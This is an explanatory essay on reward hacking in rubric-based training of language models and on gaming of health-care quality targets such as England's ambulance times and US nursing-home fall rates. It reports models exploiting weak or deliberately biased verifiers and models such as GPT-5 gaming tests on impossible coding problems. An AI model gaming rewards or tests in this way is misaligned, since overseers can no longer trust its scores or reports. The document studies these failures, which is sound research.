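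HealthBench, whose questions and criteria played no part in the training, gave a similar result. The model scored 0.214 before training. With the weak verifier, it rose to 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, still above its starting score. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall with learned reward models. With the strong verifier, the model ended at 0.316. Larger models had the same problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again began near 39 per cent and climbed by about 25 points.

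The panel is itself only a set of models. Its members scored between 79.7 and 80.9 against about 3,200 medical judgements by human experts, where 100 means perfect agreement. GPT-OSS-120B scored about the same, at 80.2, and GPT-4o-mini, the weak verifier, scored 76.3. Yet by the panel's count, GPT-4o-mini gave roughly seven times as many wrong credits during training as GPT-OSS-120B. A developer who compared the two verifiers only on a fixed set of expert judgements might well have chosen the cheaper one.

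Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They gave the model the rubric as instructions, let it write answers, and then computed

Δ = average of [log p(answer, without the rubric) − log p(answer, with the rubric)]

where p is the probability that the model itself assigns to each word fragment. Δ is normally negative and moves towards zero as the model learns to write, without seeing the rubric, as it would if it could see it. In all four runs Δ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, whereas the training verifier's score peaked at or near the very end. The same test showed how little the training achieved. With the rubric in front of it, the untrained model already scored 0.75 on the medical questions, twice what the weak verifier's training ever got out of it.

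### Planting a known bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which weaknesses a verifier has. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore put some in on purpose. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on the reward

J + α·b

J is a judge's ordinary rubric score, and b is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, a particular layout, and the model's praise of its own answer. In the main experiments, α was 0.5. The researchers recorded J separately, so they could see when the reward rose but J did not.

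They tried each feature on two sets of training data, HealthBench and VerInstruct, a set of general instructions. Gaming appeared in six of the eight runs. It began at very different times in those runs, and the researchers traced this to how often the feature occurred with good answers early in training. They measured this link with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones.

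| Training data | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which gaming began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

In both datasets, the more closely a feature correlated with success, the sooner the model found it. This is a problem for rubric designers, who would be tempted to reward surface features that usually accompany good work. The order held when the researchers changed α, but the evidence is limited to six runs with one small model.

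The model's HealthBench score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 when it was trained on the benchmark with no bias planted in the judge. The score rose only to 44.4 when the judge was biased towards certain words, and to 43.2 when the bias was towards blessings. With a bias towards self-praise, it fell to 36.1. The rubric was the same throughout, but the judge's bias dominated the training.

### When the marking is right and the answer is worse

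A perfect verifier would remove these errors, but it would still be applying an incomplete rule. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this by comparing the medical model's answers before and after training with the strong verifier. When the panel judged with the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of requests. The same three judges then compared the answers without the rubrics, and they preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent. Their ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained model lost:

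| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

One possible explanation is that about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, while less than 9 per cent concerned errors or other things to avoid. It is fairly easy to list what a good answer on ibuprofen should contain, but close to impossible to list every way it could be misleading, padded or irrelevant. The trained model's answers were almost three times as long and contained more claims, including more false ones.

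The invented rubric can reward this even though it penalises false statements. Suppose a long answer includes all three wanted points but gives a dangerously high maximum dose. It earns 8/10, or 0.8. A short answer that gives the main warning about blood pressure and kidneys, and says nothing false, earns (4 + 2)/10, or 0.6, so training would favour the answer with the dangerous dose.

The judges who worked without rubrics still had instructions to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer, which builds some bias against the trained model's style into the comparison. They also rated factual correctness by the number of errors, so a longer answer could lose points even if the share of false claims stayed the same. Counting errors makes sense for a patient, who may act on any one of them. But the 78.4 per cent depends partly on how the researchers defined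 a good answer, just as the 85.8 per cent depends on the rubric.

The disagreement was milder on HealthBench's questions, where the judges' overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. Mahmoud and colleagues found a correlation between criteria that reward the presence of content and longer answers with more false claims. They did not train the same model again with more weight on errors and padding, which would settle the cause.

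In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) show that an incomplete rule can sharply reduce a model's accuracy even when no judge is involved. They used a program to reward a model for citing cases, using legal jargon and writing at length, whether or not it gave an answer. Its accuracy on yes-or-no legal questions fell from 50 to 7 per cent, because it stated a proper answer only 11 per cent of the time, down from 90. The model may not have learned to avoid answering, since it had to put its answer last under a strict length limit and often ran out of room.

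### What rules have in their favour

The best reason to use rules despite all this is that people can find out what went wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues could trace each wrongly given credit to a criterion and compare the verifier's explanation with those of three judges. A learned reward model gives only a number. A housing adviser with no technical training could read the rubric for the tenant's letter and notice that it doesn't mention her deadline.

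Rules are also harder to game with flattery when a program checks them, because compliments have no effect on a software test. A model that grades against a rubric is more like a human reader, and the planted bias towards self-praise shows what can happen if the model favours certain language.

Yu and colleagues at Huawei therefore split the marking by criterion. If a criterion has an exact answer, such as a time or a position in a picture, a model copies the value from the response without seeing the correct one, and a program compares the two. A model judges the remaining criteria. They tried this on questions about images, with three sets of training data. Averaged over 15 benchmarks, their model scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than one whose training checked only the final answer.

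Yu and colleagues also changed how the criteria add up, so that an answer that fails any essential criterion gets no reward. If avoiding false medical statements were essential, the answer with the dangerous dose would drop from 0.8 to 0. In an ordinary weighted sum, many small successes can make up for one serious failure. A model can also score a high average while failing part of many tasks. In *GameASG-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build computer games, GPT-6 Astra passed 93.2 per cent of one group of checks on average, but met every requirement in only 55.3 per cent of the tasks.

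All of this makes the marking more accurate or changes how much each criterion counts, but it can't supply a criterion that nobody wrote. Developers can add penalties and revise a rubric as new failures turn up. They can also drop criteria at random during training so that the model can't rely on any one of them. But somebody still has to notice that the answers have got worse.

### From listed principles to explained reasons

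Written principles can cover cases that a rubric leaves out. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model judges answers by a fixed set of principles that apply to every request. A principle such as honesty covers an answer that gives the wrong dose of ibuprofen, even if nobody foresaw that error. The weak point is then the judging model, which has to work out what honesty requires in each case. Wang, Tian and colleagues point out in their survey that a model trained on another model's judgements inherits that model's blind spots.

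In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which it uses in training. The earlier version listed standalone principles, while the new one mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases.

Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest why reasons might help. After training with the strong verifier, the medical model met 60 per cent of the criteria requiring safety warnings, up from 26 per cent. Yet judges working without rubrics rated its answers slightly less safe than before. A model can satisfy "advise the user to see a doctor" with the same sentence every time. If it understood that the purpose is to get the right people to a doctor soon enough, it might tell the man with the sore back which symptoms to watch for.

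But it is harder to check whether an answer serves a rule's purpose than whether it follows the rule. Almost any verifier can tell whether an answer recommends seeing a doctor, but deciding whether it serves the purpose of that advice requires judgement about the man's situation, and the judge may mistake a well-written answer for one that does.

Researchers could test Anthropic's change directly by training two copies of one model, one on the list and one on the explanations, and comparing them in situations that neither document mentions. Comparing successive versions of Claude is a poor substitute. Mythos Preview gamed impossible coding problems less often than Opus 4.6, but the two models differ in many ways besides any document used in their training.

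Some indirect evidence favours precise rules. When Zhong and colleagues told GPT-5 only to follow the description and leave the tests alone, it gamed more than 85 per cent of the short impossible problems. When they told it to stop and report any test that contradicted the description, the rate fell to 1 per cent. OpenAI's o3 still gamed 33 per cent under the stricter wording, and on the larger software tasks a similar change lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66 to 54 per cent. The evidence is indirect because these instructions were given with the task, not used as principles in training. The researchers also knew exactly which problem the model was about to meet, whereas explaining reasons to a model is meant to help with problems that nobody foresaw.

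## What happened when care quality became a target in health services

Health services have measured the quality of care for decades, and governments have often rewarded or punished hospitals and ambulance services for the results. Their experience is the most direct evidence of what happens to measures of care when they become targets. Most of the people involved chose caring as their work, so bad faith is unlikely to explain everything that went wrong.

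Researchers usually classify care measures as structure, process or outcome, a scheme devised by the physician Avedis Donabedian. Structure is the setting, such as how many nurses a nursing home employs. Process is what staff do, and outcome is what happens to the patient as a result. *Demystifying Quality Metrics and Unveiling the True Measure of Quality of Care* (Bharadwaj and Ali, 2026) applies this scheme to US nursing homes. Many health services also ask patients about their experience. Who reports a measure also matters, because people can falsify only the records they control.

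| Measure | What it measured | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening calls that an ambulance reaches within 8 minutes (England) | Process | Ambulance services |
| Emergency patients who leave the department within 6 hours (New Zealand) | Process | Hospitals |
| Residents who have a fall with major injury (US nursing homes) | Outcome | Nursing homes |
| Patients who say that their pain was well controlled (US hospitals) | Experience | Patients |

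### England's eight-minute ambulance target

Ambulance services in England had until March 2001 to start responding within eight minutes to 75 per cent of calls that might be immediately life-threatening. Survival after a cardiac arrest depends on how soon help arrives, and officials estimated that meeting the target could save as many as 1,800 lives a year. In the year of the deadline, only three of 32 services met the target.

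In 2002 the government extended its star ratings for English hospitals to ambulance services. Each service received between zero and three stars. A service that reached fewer than 65 per cent of life-threatening emergency calls in time could expect none. Newspapers published the results, and managers' jobs depended on them. After the first hospital ratings in 2001, six of the twelve chief executives whose hospitals had no stars lost their jobs. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes the system as targets combined with "an element of terror". It argues that the system rested on the assumptions that the measured part of a service could stand for the whole and that gaming did not matter.

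In *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, Bevan and Hamblin (2009) counted how many ambulance services met each standard. There were 31 services in every year after the first.

| Standard | 2000–01 | 2001–02 | 2002–03 | 2003–04 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of life-threatening calls within 8 minutes (key target) | 3 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 26 |
| 95% of other calls within 14 minutes, or 19 in rural areas (lesser target until 2004) | 13 | 18 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
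| 75% of other calls within 8 minutes (no target) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The services improved where failure was penalised most. The lowest share of life-threatening calls reached within eight minutes at any service rose from 42 to 68 per cent, just enough to avoid a zero-star rating. For other calls, the lowest share fell from 35 to 27 per cent.

The eight-minute cut-off also defined success by arrival time alone, so a crew who arrived after 7.59 minutes met the target even if the patient died. Inspectors often heard the complaint that a crew who arrived after 8.01 minutes and saved the patient had failed. Some services allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more people within eight minutes.

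Doctors face similar incentives when a target sets a cutoff on a continuous risk. *Care that Matters* (Saver, Martin and colleagues, 2015) describes a target of systolic blood pressure below 140. A clinic gets credit for lowering a healthy patient's pressure from 141 to 139, but none for lowering a heart attack survivor's from 180 to 155, which matters far more.

### How a spike at eight minutes exposed the gaming

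An inspectorate, the Commission for Health Improvement, found that staff at one service had altered records of response times, changing times of more than eight minutes to less than eight. To see how common this was, analysts plotted the number of calls against the recorded response time for every service in England.

Response times depend on distance, traffic and how many crews are free, and none of these changes suddenly at eight minutes. A plot of accurately recorded times should therefore decline fairly smoothly past eight minutes. Several services instead had a bulge or a sharp spike at eight minutes, followed by a sudden drop. Crews hurrying to meet the target might produce a small bulge, but it is hard to see how hurrying could produce a spike at exactly eight minutes.

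The analysts tested the suspicious cases by fitting a line to the number of calls at each time between 7:01 and 8:00, then extending it to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00. Suppose a service recorded 60, 58, 56, 54, 52 and 50 calls in successive ten-second intervals before eight minutes. If the decline continued, the next minute would contain 48 + 46 + 44 + 42 + 40 + 38, or 258 calls. If the service recorded only 150, about 108 calls would be missing. In most of the cases they judged significant, the actual number fell outside the 95 per cent confidence range for the prediction.

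Inspectors found altered times at about a third of services. One service had spikes at every whole minute, but its staff were just rounding the times they entered by hand. Results had improved by up to 20 per cent since 1999. The inspectorate estimated that even the most dramatic alterations had raised a service's result by at most 6 per cent, so altered times can't explain the largest improvements.

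The 6 per cent doesn't cover every kind of gaming. If a service starts every clock thirty seconds late, the whole curve shifts to the left and stays smooth. Services also decided for themselves which calls were life-threatening, and the share of emergency calls they put in this category varied fivefold. Suppose a service has 1,000 life-threatening calls and reaches 600 in time, or 60 per cent. If it moves 200 of the late calls into a less urgent category, it has reached 600 out of 800, or 75 per cent, and meets the target without any ambulance arriving sooner.

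Staff at many services alleged that this happened, but the inspectorate found hard evidence of it only once. The fivefold variation lasted from 2001 to 2005. If each service kept its own definition throughout, the variation would make comparisons between services unfair but would not explain why nearly all of them improved. In 2006, after whistle-blowers at one service came forward, an audit found that six of the 31 services had recorded response times inaccurately. Some had started the clock late, and some had changed a call's category afterwards to fit the response time.

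The gaming continued after it was discovered. The inspectorate had identified Wiltshire's ambulance service as one of the worst offenders, but auditors later found that its control-room staff had changed the times of nearly 600 life-threatening calls between April 2005 and July 2006, after at least two changes of leadership.

### The same target in Wales and Scotland

Wales set the same target for the same year but didn't rank or publicly shame its services. When the Welsh service missed the target, officials lowered it to 65 per cent and then to 60, and the service missed those as well. Scotland's service also reached fewer than 60 per cent of life-threatening calls in time, and Northern Ireland's reached 51 per cent in 2005–06. England averaged 75 per cent from 2003.

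The difference between England and the others is larger than the inspectorate's estimate of the effect of altered times, so the pressure in England probably did get ambulances to some patients sooner. A lack of money probably doesn't explain the Welsh results, because Wales spent more per person than rural English services and did worse. Auditors in Wales blamed inflexible shifts, old vehicles and poor management, and London and East Anglia had recovered from similar problems.

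The comparison is weaker for Scotland and Northern Ireland, which set later deadlines. Bevan and Hamblin acknowledge that it also can't separate the effect of public shame from that of the threat to managers' jobs. Hamblin worked for the Healthcare Commission, which published the final star ratings.

Even an accurately recorded response time would only be a proxy for survival. The Scottish study behind the target found that 6 per cent of people whose hearts stopped outside hospital lived to leave hospital when an ambulance reached them within 14 minutes. It estimated that reaching them within eight or five minutes would raise this to between 8 and 10 per cent. But the star ratings didn't record how many patients survived. Bevan and Hamblin suggest also counting how often crews restarted a patient's heart. If response times fell and that number didn't rise, there would be reason to check whether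 the times were recorded accurately.

### New Zealand's six-hour target

Gaming can occur even when the penalties are mild. In 2009 New Zealand set its hospitals a target of admitting, discharging or transferring 95 per cent of emergency-department patients within six hours. The health ministry published results every three months and the minister informally pressured chief executives, but New Zealand had no equivalent of the English star ratings. In *Gaming New Zealand’s Emergency Department Target*, Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019) studied records from four hospitals between 2007 and 2012 and drew on 68 interviews with staff.

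They looked for clues in the recorded times, as the English analysts had. Among stays of 360 to 369 minutes, about 10 per cent should end in a zero. A much higher share suggests that someone entered exactly six hours for patients who had stayed longer. At one hospital it reached 24 per cent. The researchers also measured the height of any spike just before the limit:

spike = a − (b + c) / 2

The height of the spike is the percentage of admitted patients who left the department in the last 15 minutes before the limit, minus the average of the percentages for the 15 minutes before that and the 15 minutes after the limit. If these percentages are 9, 4 and 2, the spike is 6 points high. In 2009 only one of the four hospitals had a spike, and it was small. By 2012 three had spikes of around 4 points and the fourth had one of more than 8.

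Interviewees at all four hospitals described stopping the clock while patients were still in the department. One said that charge nurses scanned patients out before the six hours were up even if they hadn't left, and called the practice "quite unsafe". Hospitals also moved patients into short-stay units, where the clock no longer ran. This can be good care for someone who needs a few more hours of observation, so a spike in transfers doesn't show how many were made only to meet the target.

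One hospital sent patients referred by family doctors straight to its short-stay unit but still counted them as emergency patients. In 2012, 24 per cent of its recorded stays were shorter than 15 minutes. If all of these count as automatic successes, then to reach 95 per cent overall the hospital needed to get only 93.4 per cent of its other patients out in time. It reported 97.8 per cent at the end of that year, so about 97.1 per cent of the others met the limit. On these figures, the practice added less than one point to the result. Stopped clocks and late transfers could have added more, but the records don't show how much.

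The two hospitals that gamed the target most had little else in common. One spent about $6 per visit on meeting the target, and its chief executive put heavy pressure on emergency staff, who had few ways to comply without gaming. The other spent about $32 per visit and had a large new short-stay unit, and its senior managers planned the response across the whole hospital. At a third hospital, where managers pushed less and some clinicians refused to falsify times, staff gamed less and the hospital missed the target. Tenbensel and colleagues conclude that the strategies of senior managers mattered more than the morals of frontline staff.

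The target also helped patients, mostly in its first 18 months, before gaming became intense. Hospitals gamed more as they got closer to 95 per cent, probably because they made the simpler improvements first and then found it easier to change the records than to free more beds. Similarly, when models were trained against a weak verifier, a growing share of their new credit came from the verifier's mistakes. In *Beyond Targets*, Hamblin and Shuker (2020) describe this kind of gaming as "gilding the lily" of an improvement that was real at first. They point out that a six-hour limit only roughly represents the aim, which was to prevent needlessly long waits.

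### Serious falls in US nursing homes

Measuring outcomes may not solve the problem, even when the outcome matters in itself, as a resident's broken hip does. US nursing homes must record serious falls in their regular assessments of residents. Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, uses these records to publish each home's fall rate on a website for families. The rate for long-stay residents also counts towards the home's five-star rating, and Medicare plans to make payments depend on the fall rate too. A home that reports a fall therefore looks worse.

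Nursing homes report their residents' serious falls, and hospitals separately bill Medicare for treating the injuries. *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), from the US health department's Office of Inspector General, compared the two records. It identified 42,236 serious falls that put residents in hospital between July 2022 and June 2023, and nursing homes had failed to report 18,369 of them. One home in New York reported three of its 13 such falls. Its published rate of serious falls was 1.3 per cent, against a national average of 3.4 per cent, and it had a five-star rating.

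Homes with the best published fall rates, from 0 to 2 per cent, had left out almost two-thirds of the falls. Those with the worst, at 5 per cent or more, had left out about a third. This is partly because leaving out falls lowers the published rate. For example, if two homes each have 100 residents, six of whom have a serious fall, and one home reports two of them while the other reports four, their published rates are 2 and 4 per cent. The less honest or less careful home looks twice as safe. Families who choose the home with the lowest rate are partly selecting for unreported falls, much as a company that picks the highest-scoring model partly selects for luck.

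The figures could be the same if the homes had simply been careless, and the HHS Office of Inspector General did not investigate why falls went unreported. But carelessness alone wouldn't explain why for-profit homes left out 45 per cent of falls and government-owned homes 33 per cent, unless the two groups also differed in their staff, residents or paperwork. Homes missed 54 per cent of falls among short-stay residents but 27 per cent among long-stay residents, perhaps because staff knew the long-stay residents better. The star rating uses only the long-stay rate, so its error is probably smaller than the headline figure suggests.

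Home health agencies, which care for people in their own homes, did even worse. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* (2023) found that they had not reported 55 per cent of the falls it examined.

The nursing-home ratings still contain some information. According to the law firm AGG's *OIG Reports Examine Trends in Nursing Home Fall Incidents and Underreporting*, a companion study found that serious falls were more common in homes with fewer stars and fewer nurses. Bharadwaj and Ali compared the ratings with COVID-19 infections and deaths in 15,416 homes. Staffing levels and inspectors' findings were clearly related to these outcomes, but the components of the star rating were not. This is a rough test of the ratings, because infections also depend on how widely the virus is spreading nearby, and the homes reported the infections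 themselves. Still, the more informative measures came largely from payroll records and outside inspectors.

A death is much harder to leave out of the records than a fall, but hospitals can influence their death rates by choosing their patients. In 1989 New York began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. By 1992 it had the lowest adjusted rate of any US state. Bevan and Hamblin cite one study that credits the hospitals with real improvements and another that found such reports give hospitals a reason to turn away difficult cases. A surgeon who refuses the sickest patients can have an excellent record that is also accurate, while the patients who most need the operation go without it.

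### Pain scores and opioids

Patients' answers are harder to falsify, since hospital staff don't fill in the questionnaires. To raise the score, a hospital has to change how patients feel, or at least what they remember. US hospitals have used a standard patient survey since 2006. According to a timeline from the Quality Reporting Center (2016), Medicare began publishing the results in 2008 and factoring them into hospital payments in 2012.

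The survey included questions about pain, which patients answered between two days and six weeks after leaving hospital, when many still had prescriptions for opioids, strong painkillers that can be addictive. Critics feared that doctors were prescribing more opioids to get better scores. Medicare replied in January 2016 that the pain questions had a negligible effect on a hospital's total payment (Quality Reporting Center, 2016). Six months later it proposed removing them from the payment formula, starting in the 2018 financial year. The US hospital association reported that Medicare would keep collecting and publishing the answers (AHA, 2016), so hospitals would lose the financial incentive but still have a reason to protect their public scores.

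Some clinicians felt pressure. In interviews for *Clinical perspectives on hospitals’ role in the opioid epidemic*, several blamed the payment policy for inappropriate opioid use, and one said that hospitals did not want to see "not satisfied" in answer to the pain question. But the survey wasn't the only influence on clinicians, and they might have prescribed more opioids even without it. *Perioperative Pain Management and Opioid Stewardship* describes how the body that accredits US hospitals introduced pain standards in 2001, after which pain became known as the "fifth vital sign", alongside measurements such as blood pressure and heart rate.

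Jay Lee and colleagues at the University of Michigan examined whether hospitals that prescribed more opioids had better pain scores. They divided 47 Michigan hospitals into five groups by the quantity of opioids that surgical patients obtained in the month after discharge. In the group that prescribed least, 69.5 per cent of patients said their pain was always well controlled, according to AJMC, compared with 69.1 per cent in the group that prescribed most. Michigan OPEN's *Postoperative Opioid Prescribing and the Pain Scores on Hospital Consumer Assessment* concludes that clinicians can reduce initial prescriptions without harming patient satisfaction or their hospital's income.

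This is good evidence that prescribing extra opioids was a poor way to raise the score. It is weaker evidence that nobody tried, because a doctor who wrongly believed that prescriptions improved scores would still have written more of them. The study also compared hospitals during a single period, so it couldn't show whether prescribing rose when the payments began. *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy* (Bloom, Manjunath and colleagues, 2021) compared patients before and after a hospital group cut its opioid prescriptions for hip surgery. Satisfaction didn't change, but only 25 of the 113 patients had surgery after the cut, too few to rule out a modest effect.

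Another study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How well did Medicare pay-for-performance work?* (2021), suggests that the payments did influence the pain scores. It matched similar hospitals and compared how their results changed under the payment scheme. Pain management was the only satisfaction measure that improved. Hospitals could have achieved this by prescribing more drugs, but also by checking on patients more often or explaining what to expect. The researchers warned that removing the pain questions might make the scheme less effective at improving patients' experience.

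People have nevertheless retold the episode as a standard case of gaming. Venkatesh, Raza and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging reimbursement strategies to guide value-based adoption and utilization of medical AI*, use it to illustrate Goodhart's law. They accurately say that Medicare acted on "growing concerns" about overprescription, and they cite Lee's study, but they don't mention that the study found no link between scores and prescribing. Of the four measures in the table, officials stopped paying for only this one, which has the weakest evidence of gaming.

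### The case for targets

People seldom game measures without consequences, but such measures rarely change anything. Bevan and Hamblin describe an experiment in which the health researcher Judith Hibbard and colleagues used a report ranking 24 hospitals in Wisconsin. The public could read the results for one group of hospitals, while managers at a second group received theirs privately and a third group received nothing. The hospitals with public results made significantly greater efforts to improve. They neither expected to lose patients nor lost any, but the managers of those with poor results worried about their reputations.

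For years, Scotland published hospitals' death and readmission rates in reports that deliberately avoided ranking the hospitals. Evaluators found that hospital staff rarely used these reports. The lack of public shaming may not have been the only reason, because the data were also poor and hard to interpret. But Bevan and Hamblin conclude that people probably won't take a system seriously if it gives them no reason to game it. They would keep the pressure on hospitals and design the system from the start to catch gaming.

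The best record of sustained improvement comes from Ontario, where an agency has set targets for cancer care since 2005. It ranks regional networks each quarter, reviews their results with them, and can withdraw funds. *Incentivizing performance in health care* (Li and Evans, 2022) cites a finding that 89 per cent of the indicators the agency prioritised over 15 years showed sustained improvement. This evidence comes from the targeted indicators themselves, so it would be seriously weakened if networks had learned to game them. But Ontario's cancer survival is also better than the Canadian average on most indicators, though it may already have been better before the targets were introduced.

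Li and Evans reviewed 41 papers on such systems, added their own interviews, and listed 48 unintended consequences. Some were good, such as pride in a strong result and new cooperation between organisations. Gaming was among the harms reported most often in the papers. The 147 people interviewed about Ontario's cancer and kidney care complained more about paperwork, low morale and scores that didn't account for local circumstances than about gaming. The interviews may understate gaming, because Evans worked for the agency when she conducted them and people are probably readier to complain about paperwork than to admit altering data.

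## Measures of care proposed for AI

Ambulance response times and fall rates each measure a small part of care. Some people who want to judge AI by care have started from a general theory of what caring involves and proposed a measure for each part of it.

### The ethics of care

The ethics of care is an approach to moral philosophy that starts from people's dependence on one another. The political theorist Joan Tronto divides caring into phases, each of which requires a particular quality. In the case of the rent rise, it takes attentiveness to notice that the tenant has only four days left to object. Somebody then has to take responsibility for helping her, and writing a sound letter takes competence. Responsiveness means finding out whether the letter helped, and trying again if it didn't. A fifth quality, solidarity, concerns whether the wider arrangements are just, for example whether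 a tenant who speaks little English can get the same help.

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, and Caroline Green, director of research at Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI, have applied Tronto's ideas to AI. On their project's website, Civic AI, they object to systems that try to learn a fixed objective from old data. They argue that the goal changes when people who had been ignored speak up. Written rules have a similar limit, since a rubric can list only the needs its writers have noticed.

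In Civic AI, Tang and Green also argue that people are entitled to a say in decisions that affect their lives. They conclude that an AI system that gave people no say would fail them, even if it could predict everyone's wishes and make better decisions than any vote. Someone who judges institutions purely by their results will reject this argument, and better measurement can't settle that disagreement.

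Critics, including some who work on care ethics, reply that care is too intimate and partial to guide institutions, let alone machines. A government has only records of the millions of people it serves, not the personal knowledge a nurse has of her patient. Tronto had already argued for extending care to politics in *Caring Democracy* (2013). Tang and Green try to turn the supposed weaknesses of care into limits on AI. In their view, a system that looks after one river should not manage the forest, and a system that serves others should accept being switched off. They concede that the translation is not always exact, and that a system with narrow limits can become insular or passive.

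### The 6-Pack of Care

Tang and Green call their framework the 6-Pack of Care. Its first five "packs" correspond to Tronto's phases, and the sixth, symbiosis, is meant to stop a useful system from becoming permanent or too powerful. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* describes it as a complement to existing safety methods and "not as a finished framework". Each pack has one main public measure, which Civic AI defines roughly as follows:

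| Quality | Measure | What it is meant to show |
|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Representation gap | Which affected groups are missing from the record or badly under-represented |
| Responsibility | Promise fidelity | The share of important promises that have a named owner and proper authority, and that the owner keeps |
| Competence | Verified execution rate | The share of audited decisions that stay within agreed limits and leave a usable record |
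| Responsiveness | Trust-under-loss | Whether people trust the system more after a bad outcome and an attempt to repair it |
| Solidarity | Bridge index | Whether different groups take part in shared decisions and endorse the same ones |
| Symbiosis | Exit readiness | Whether the system could hand over or shut down on schedule without harming anyone |

Each community would decide what level of a measure is good enough. The project's main example is an invented chatbot, the flood-bot, which helps people claim emergency cash after a city floods. One claimant, Elena, works night shifts at a hospital and lost her paper lease in the flood.

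Nobody appears to have tested any of the six measures while money or reputations depended on the result, so the following ways of gaming them are thought experiments. They use the flood-bot example, but the figures and most of the tricks do not come from Tang and Green.

### How each measure could improve without better care

Calculating the representation gap requires comparing the people in the record with a list of the people affected. In the flood story, the city's own team sorts people's needs, and a public dashboard shows whom it has reached. Suppose the flood affects 10,000 people, including 2,000 who rent rooms informally and are on no official list. The team hears from 6,400 of the others and none of the informal renters, so it has reached 64 per cent. If it defines "affected" as having a registered address in the flooded area, it has reached 6,400 out of 8,000, or 80 per cent, and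 the gap shrinks although the team has listened to nobody new. This is a serious problem for a measure of attentiveness, because the people who most need to be noticed are also the least likely to be on the list.

Promise fidelity depends on a published document that Civic AI calls an engagement contract. It sets out what the system is for, who is responsible for each promise, when someone must pause the system, and what people receive if it fails them. A named official keeps a ledger of the promises, and independent auditors compare it with what happened. The flood-bot's contract promises a decision within 48 hours on claims from people who have lost their livelihoods. If the city decides 700 of 1,000 such claims within that time and 950 within a week, it keeps 70 per cent of its promises. If it had promised a decision within a week, it would have kept 95 per cent with the same service,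 and the auditors would find nothing wrong with the ledger. Tang and Green also want to link a supplier's pay to the promises it keeps, which would give the supplier a strong reason to promise less.

For the verified execution rate, auditors check whether a decision followed the rules and left a record of the rule applied, the sources used and the degree of uncertainty. They also check whether a new rule stayed within its release limits. In Civic AI's version of the story, the city first tries a change on a tenth of claims and reverses it if appeals exceed 15 per cent. Suppose a fifth of the claimants want to appeal, but half of them give up because the form is long and in English. The recorded appeal rate is then 10 per cent, and the change goes ahead. Even with an easy form, the bot could refuse Elena for lacking a paper lease, cite the rule correctly and leave a perfect record. The decision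 would count as well executed even though the rule was bad for flood victims. Tang and Green's next measure covers whether the help worked.

Trust-under-loss is measured by asking the people whom a decision harmed. Civic AI's procedure includes going back to those who appealed, but their answers may not represent everyone harmed. If the bot wrongly refuses 100 people, 40 of them appeal, and 30 of those 40 later say they trust the system more, the score is 75 per cent. If only 6 of the 60 who never appealed would say the same, the true figure for all 100 is 36 per cent.

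A city could also raise this score by making small mistakes that are easy to fix. *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (Brian Christian, 2025) describes a girl whose father praised her for sweeping up crumbs. She tipped them back onto the floor to sweep them up again and earn more praise. A bot that wrongly refuses easy claims, then apologises and pays within the hour, could earn trust in much the same way.

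Civic AI argues that measures like this are "incredibly hard to fake" because they need the approval of people who have reason to be hostile. Such people are harder to please than supporters, but the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment had a financial reason to catch errors, and the trained models still misled them more often. A measure of trust still depends on approval, even when that approval comes from the people with the most reason to withhold it.

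The bridge index rewards agreement between groups that usually disagree. Suppose renters make up 80 per cent of the city and homeowners 20 per cent. One relief plan has the support of 90 per cent of renters and 20 per cent of homeowners, and a second has the support of 65 per cent of each group. The first plan wins a simple vote, 76 per cent to 65. If each plan's score is instead its support in the group that likes it less, the second wins, 65 to 20. This is only one simple way of scoring agreement, but it shows how a bridge index can protect a minority that the majority would outvote under ordinary approval ratings.

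Under the scheme in Civic AI, platforms would publish the index and outside parties would check it, but a platform could still choose which questions to ask. If majorities of both groups endorse four out of ten decisions, the rate is 40 per cent. Adding ten uncontroversial votes, such as one on thanking the volunteers, would raise it to 14 out of 20, or 70 per cent, without settling the dispute over compensation. Renters and homeowners might also agree on a plan whose costs fall on the informal renters, who belong to neither group. An earlier version of Civic AI warned of a related problem, that people would write messages merely to look "bridging".

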